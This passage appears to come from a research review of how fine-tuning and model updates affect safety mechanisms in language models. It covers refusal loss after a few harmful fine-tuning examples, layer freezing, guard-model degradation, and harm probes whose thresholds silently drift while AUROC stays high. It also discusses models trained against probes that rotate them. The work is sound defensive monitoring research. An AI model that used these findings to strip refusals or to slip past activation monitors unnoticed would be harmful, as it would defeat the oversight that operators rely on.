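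In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze preserved nearly all refusals, while freezing the same number of top layers worked much worse, so the location of the frozen layers matters in these models. In Yi, both freezes worked about equally well, so the benefit may come only from training fewer layers. OLMo-2-13B is excluded because fine-tuning on five or ten harmful examples did not remove its refusals even without a freeze.

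The protection can run out quickly. In Llama it still held at ten harmful examples and had collapsed by 25.

A provider is more likely to meet harmful examples mixed into a legitimate dataset. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful. With 5 harmful examples and layers 0 to 17 frozen, the refusal rate stayed between 0.74 and 0.92, compared with 0.00 to 0.10 with nothing frozen. The share of unsafe replies was 8% to 16% instead of 78% to 94%. The model still learned most of what it would have learned about its task without the freeze. With 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to between 0.08 and 0.14, and with 35 it was at most 0.04.

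The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share, so it would be risky to conclude from this that freezing tolerates 5% harmful data in general. All the mixed datasets had 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones, and the results closely follow those for five, ten and 25 harmful examples on their own. A customer with 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would have 500 harmful examples, five times the largest number that Lee and colleagues tried on any model. They recommend that anyone who proposes freezing layers report the amount of harmful data at which it fails as well as the range in which it helps.

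Freezing layers is an easy precaution against accidental contamination, and a provider can combine it with others. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) also starts by finding the layers most sensitive to safety, but it uses their activations to pick out training examples that would weaken a model's refusals, including some that look harmless. Removing those examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning.

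*RefusalGuard* (2026) lets the model adapt while preserving the structure of the activations involved in refusal. It attributes the loss of refusals to three changes during ordinary fine-tuning: the directions involved in refusal drift, their geometry becomes distorted, and updates for the new task increasingly interfere with them. With this method, attacks succeeded about as rarely as on the original models, and performance on the new tasks remained competitive. Because it protects a representation rather than a fixed set of weights, the failure of layer freezing doesn't directly apply to it. It would still need the test that layer freezing failed, in which the person doing the training knows the defense.

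### What a probe can still read after refusals are gone

A model that has lost its refusals can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes at four depths in each of the six original models, then applied them unchanged to the same models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. With three runs per model, this gave 72 cases. The 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts came from a single dataset, which limited how well word counts could separate them (AUROC 0.834 to 0.846).

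The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and exceeded the word-count baseline in 67 of the 72 cases. But with the threshold set on the original model, accuracy was at most 60% (guessing would give 50%) in 49 of them.

AUROC can stay high while accuracy falls if fine-tuning shifts all the scores together. Suppose harmful prompts score between 2 and 4 on the original model and harmless ones between −4 and −2, with the threshold at 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the harmful prompts score −3 to −1 and the harmless ones −9 to −7. Every harmful prompt still ranks above every harmless one, so AUROC is still 1, but the probe now classifies every prompt as harmless. In Lee and colleagues' tests, accuracy at the old threshold tended to be lower when the average score had moved further (a rank correlation of −0.80). In a related test with twice as many harmful as harmless prompts, accuracy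 was often close to 33%, the accuracy of a probe that flags nothing.

An operator who looked only at AUROC would think such a detector was working while it missed most harmful requests. The obvious remedy is to set a new threshold, which requires only harmless prompts if the threshold is the value that 5% of them exceed. On four models, accuracy with the new thresholds ranged from 45% to 97%. The original probes had seen all of these prompts during training, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with new ones. AUROC in this test was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word counts. The new threshold raised average balanced accuracy from 60% to 71%, which is better but still mediocre.

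Safety training also accounts for little of the surviving AUROC. Lee and colleagues trained fresh probes on the base versions of three of the models, using the same prompts and tokens. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models made from them. Safety training added 0.026 to 0.043 at each depth. The rest was already present after pretraining, before the models had learned to refuse anything, so it is not surprising that it remains after the refusals are lost.

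This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues, who saw no gap between normal and malicious requests in base models. But a cosine compares whole activations, while a probe can pick out one small difference. Take a base model in which harmless requests have activations near (10, 0.5) and malicious ones near (10, −0.5). The cosine between them is

(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995,

so the two look almost identical, yet a probe that reads only the second entry separates them perfectly. If safety training moves the activations to (10, 4) and (10, −4), the cosine drops to (100 − 16)/(100 + 16) = 0.72. A gap now appears in the plot of cosines, but the probe does no better than before. Safety training may thus enlarge a distinction that the base model already made, perhaps because the chat model needs a larger signal to act on.

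For someone running a monitor, the lasting separability matters more than its origin, and the main practical problem is that the threshold moves. Resetting the threshold can also lower accuracy. When Lee and colleagues reset it on a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data, balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the depth.

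## What later training does to a harm detector

Later training can damage a harm detector, or the model it guards, in three ways. Training the guarded model to classify requests may make it worse at its other tasks. Adapting a guard model to a new domain may cause it to lose its ability to detect harm. And updating a model may mean that a probe no longer fits the model it reads, even though the probe's weights haven't changed.

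### The guarded model's other abilities

Neither a linear probe nor a classifier that branches off a frozen model can make the guarded model forget anything. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, training changes only copies of the upper layers, so the original layers compute exactly what they did before.

The drawback is that the layers below the branch never adapt to the classification task. This made little difference on the Claude models, where one retrained layer did nearly as well as a fully retrained copy. But the guarded model also learns nothing from the harm labels. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports what a model can learn from them. The researchers took models without working refusals and trained them to lower a harm probe's score, with a penalty for straying from their original outputs. When the probe stayed frozen, training moved the models'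 activations across the probe's boundary, but the models still wrote mostly harmful replies. When the researchers kept retraining the probe, harmful compliance fell substantially, with a modest loss of usefulness.

It is harder to say how much a model would forget if a developer trained it directly as a classifier. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* distinguishes a model's knowledge from its *task alignment*, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. The researchers trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

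To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Copies taken during those 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and copies from the end of training recovered to 96%. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must still have had them. They call this *spurious forgetting*. They found the same in the Llama 2 model that had lost its refusals after ten identity examples. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals restored its refusals almost completely.

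They then compared ways to prevent the loss.

| Training on the new questions | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| All layers, then part of the weight change subtracted | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| All layers, with 20% of the old questions mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| All layers, with 50% of the old questions mixed in | 80.6% | 99.9% |

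Their argument for freezing uses a simplified network of L linear layers with a residual stream. If training changes each layer's weights by at most ε, and the weights themselves have size at most δ, then

shift in the final activation ≤ L · ε · (1 + δ)^(L−1) · |h(0)|.

Freezing a layer removes its contribution to this shift. The bound gives equal reason to freeze the top layers, so the reason for choosing the bottom layers comes from the experiments, in which the changes in activations started there and spread upward.

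Freezing can also make it harder for a model to learn its new task. Freezing the bottom three layers raised the average score on a sequence of eight instruction-following tasks from 47.4 to 53.2, but it lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8% when the task was to learn corrected facts. Freezing only the bottom layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised that rate to 70.9%. The researchers think that a model needs more freedom to change when a task's format and content are new to it.

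A developer who trains the guarded model as a classifier should therefore mix in ordinary conversations, which will probably preserve more of the model's other abilities than freezing layers does. A sudden drop on other tasks early in training does not necessarily mean the model has lost those abilities.

### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

A separate guard model is used only to detect harm, but a company may want to adapt it to medical or legal text. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on harmless data affects three guards: LlamaGuard-3-8B, WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B. Each was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, using low-rank adapters in the attention and MLP layers.

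They measured how well each guard's activations separated 40 harmful from 40 harmless prompts (with some repeats) by

separation = |m₁ − m₀| / (s₁ + s₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average harmful and harmless activations, and s₁ and s₀ the average distances of prompts from their own class average. They also gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words of refusal. The table shows each measure in the original guard, after fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with a remedy that they propose. Separation is for the last layer.

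| Guard | Refusals | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% → 75% | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 |
| LlamaGuard | 5% → 15% → 25% | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% → 20% | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data can destroy a guard model's safety. They suggest that Granite Guardian degraded most because it concentrates the distinction between harmful and harmless in a few directions, which the fine-tuning overwrites.

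The Granite result, however, may come from a faulty run. The separation, the distance between the class averages, and two measures of similarity to the original activations were all 0.00, and gradual damage would be unlikely to reduce all four to zero. They would all be zero if the fine-tuned model's activations had been recorded as zeros, for example because of a numerical failure. Such a failure could also explain why all 20 of the model's outputs were incoherent. Unless the run is repeated, the result is weak evidence about what fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples normally does.

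The refusal test also fits guard models poorly, because they are designed to label requests as safe or unsafe. The original LlamaGuard is a working classifier, but it "refused" only one of 20 prompts before fine-tuning and three after.

Hossain and colleagues ran a larger test on WildGuard, using harmful prompts from four benchmarks and having LlamaGuard judge whether each attack succeeded. After fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. It rose on all four benchmarks, including from 14% to 27% on AdvBench. Yet the separation of WildGuard's activations had slightly increased. Harm could still be decoded from the activations, but the guard used that information less reliably, so checking activations alone would have missed the damage.

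The guards' activations moved little at half depth and a lot from about 65% of depth onward. The amount of movement poorly predicts the damage. WildGuard's activations moved the least of the three, but its refusal rate still fell by 30 percentage points.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

total loss = task loss + λ · [sum over layers of |F · U(h − h_orig)|²].

Here h_orig is the original guard's activation for the same safety prompt. U selects 32 directions at each layer, including the one between the class averages, and F gives more weight to directions along which the activations are large. The factor λ grows when the task and the penalty push the weights in opposite directions. The penalty therefore restricts change only along the directions that matter most for telling harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, attacks on WildGuard succeeded 3.6% of the time,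 less often than on the original guard. All these tests use harmful prompts, so the improvement may partly come from the guard flagging more prompts in general, including harmless ones.

Alpaca is also unusually poor data for fine-tuning a guard. It trains a model to follow instructions, which could overwrite the guard's tendency to give verdicts while leaving intact the information it uses to reach them. Retraining the damaged guards on a few labeled requests would show whether their forgetting was spurious, meaning that this information survived. A company that adapts a guard with labeled requests from its own domain, mixed with some of the original training data, should run less risk of damaging it.

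### Probes moved from a base model to its successors

A probe can become unreliable even if nobody changes it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled using 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

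Tsatsos sorted the 450 prompts of XSTest into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart. Each group was the test set once, while the other seven were used to choose a layer and train the probe. To compare layers, Tsatsos held out each of the seven in turn, trained a mean-difference probe on the other six, and chose the layer with the best average result on the held-out groups. The chosen layer varied widely with the test group, from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. Using one fixed layer per model family gave similar results, changing AUROC by between −0.019 and +0.027.

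Tsatsos also measured how far the mean-difference direction between unsafe and safe prompts, called the *safety direction*, had rotated in each successor.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change | Distilled: rotation | Chat: change | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
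| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The probes ranked prompts about as well on the successors as on the models they came from, and the size of the rotation did not predict how much their performance changed. With only eight overlapping training sets per model, a loss of a few hundredths can't be ruled out. But results were similar on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, with changes ranging from −0.015 to +0.053.

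Distillation also rotates directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 such directions from labels like whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts.

### How a direction can rotate while the classes stay apart

A probe's score depends only on the activation's position along the probe's weight vector, so changes perpendicular to that vector don't affect the score. Suppose activations have two entries, the old probe reads only the first, and prompts in each class scatter around their center with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The table compares two successor models whose safety directions have both rotated by 30°.

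| Model | Harmful center | Harmless center | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Successor that turns the centers | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Successor that adds a difference | (1, 0.58) | (−1, −0.58) | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Turning the centers shrinks the gap the old probe measures to cos 30°, or 87% of its former size. The other successor keeps the old gap and adds a new one along the second entry, so the line between its centers points in a new direction, but the old probe's scores don't change. A probe trained on this successor would do better than the old one because it could use both entries.

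Real successors seem to do some of both. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% expected if distillation had only turned the safety direction. This comparison rests on four models, and in the chat models the old probes did not consistently keep more than expected. Probes trained on the successors beat the original probes in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052 AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar gain for probes that detect true statements, which had lower error on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base version.

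Larger rotations are possible. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that continually updated probes rotated by up to about 90° when researchers trained models against them, although harm stayed linearly readable. If the centers turn by 90° and nothing else changes, there is no gap between them along the old probe's direction, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

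### When the ranking does suffer

Other updates have done more damage to probes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes for harmfulness and three other labels on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them after twelve kinds of update. Storing the weights with fewer bits (*quantization*) barely affected the probes, with median AUROC changes between −0.002 and −0.006. The median change was −0.037 after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, and −0.057 after fine-tuning a quantized model with such adapters.

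Across all the updates, the harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 36% of cases. The share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The updated models still contained the information needed to detect harmfulness, since probes retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in a sample of 42 cases.

Why Duan's probes degraded more than Tsatsos's is unclear, but token position is a likelier reason than layer choice. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where activations mostly reflect the coming reply, and fine-tuning changes replies. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. Layer choice is an unlikely reason because a mean-difference probe in Tsatsos's tests lost at most 0.03 AUROC at any layer. The fine-tuning also differed, and Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure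 of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a median loss of only about 0.009 with adapters on a Mistral model.

A shared origin probably explains much of the transfer between a base model and its successors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were trained separately but have activations of the same length, and found that the probes performed at chance.

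Bakker and Louizos get around this by describing each text through its angles to a fixed set of several hundred *anchor* texts. They join a model's activations from all layers into one vector g(x), and the probe's i-th input is

arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (|g(x)| |g(aᵢ)|) ),

where aᵢ is the i-th anchor. Rotating all the activations together changes none of these angles. After an update, the operator only has to run the anchors through the new model, without any labels. These probes held up better than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen models on refusals. They even worked across separately trained models, though less well. For detecting unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, AUROC was 0.949 on the original model and 0.864 on another, and it was only 0.575 to 0.792 on three newer model families.

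### Rechecking the ranking, the threshold and the false positive rate

An operator who checks only how well a probe ranks prompts, as measured by AUROC, can miss a serious failure at the threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes and threshold flagged 38% to 68%, although AUROC had barely changed. AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift together, as they did in the models that no longer refused after harmful fine-tuning.

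Even on the base models, the probes partly react to alarming wording. Their AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier.

Shire and Kim measured how official updates to public models affect a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets. The table shows four of the results. The false positive rates marked "about" are calculated from before-and-after ratios.

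| Update | False positive rate afterward | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | About 2.3% | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | About 1% | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | About 0.06% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the last row, the probe flagged so few prompts that it missed most of the harmful ones, and AUROC did not reflect this. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests that started from base models. In nine other tests, mostly between chat versions, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

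Small shifts in the scores are enough to raise the false positive rate. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. When an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. A 20% larger standard deviation with the same mean raises the rate from 1% to 2.6%. In about 90% of 63 tests, the changes in mean and standard deviation together accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

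Safety training may be especially likely to raise false positives. After 25 steps of fine-tuning a Mistral model, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with a safety dataset, versus 1.6 times with Alpaca. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe classifies as harmful.

Based on simulated changes in classifier inputs, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers after every model update. That is the safest policy, but three separate checks can show whether it is necessary.

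Checking the ranking requires labeled harmful and harmless prompts. If AUROC has dropped, the operator can train a new probe or fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Duan fitted such maps without labels, and in all 111 cases that needed repair, they recovered at least half the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. The threshold may still be wrong after the ranking is repaired. With one common way of fitting the map, Shire and Kim found that the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 models or datasets they tried.

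The operator can reset the threshold with stored harmless prompts, as with the models that had lost their refusals. Doing this with 1,000 prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in the nine tests that started from base models. Any single threshold is less certain because it depends on about ten prompts, which gives the false positive rate a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

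The operator then has to measure the false positive rate on harmless prompts not used to set the threshold, and count hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones) separately. After Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate on general harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before.

Resetting the probe's threshold restores its false positive rate but not its detection rate. After Mistral-7B was updated from base to chat model, the probe caught 79% of harmful prompts at the old threshold, but only because it also flagged many harmless ones. With the threshold reset to give a 1% false positive rate, it caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update.
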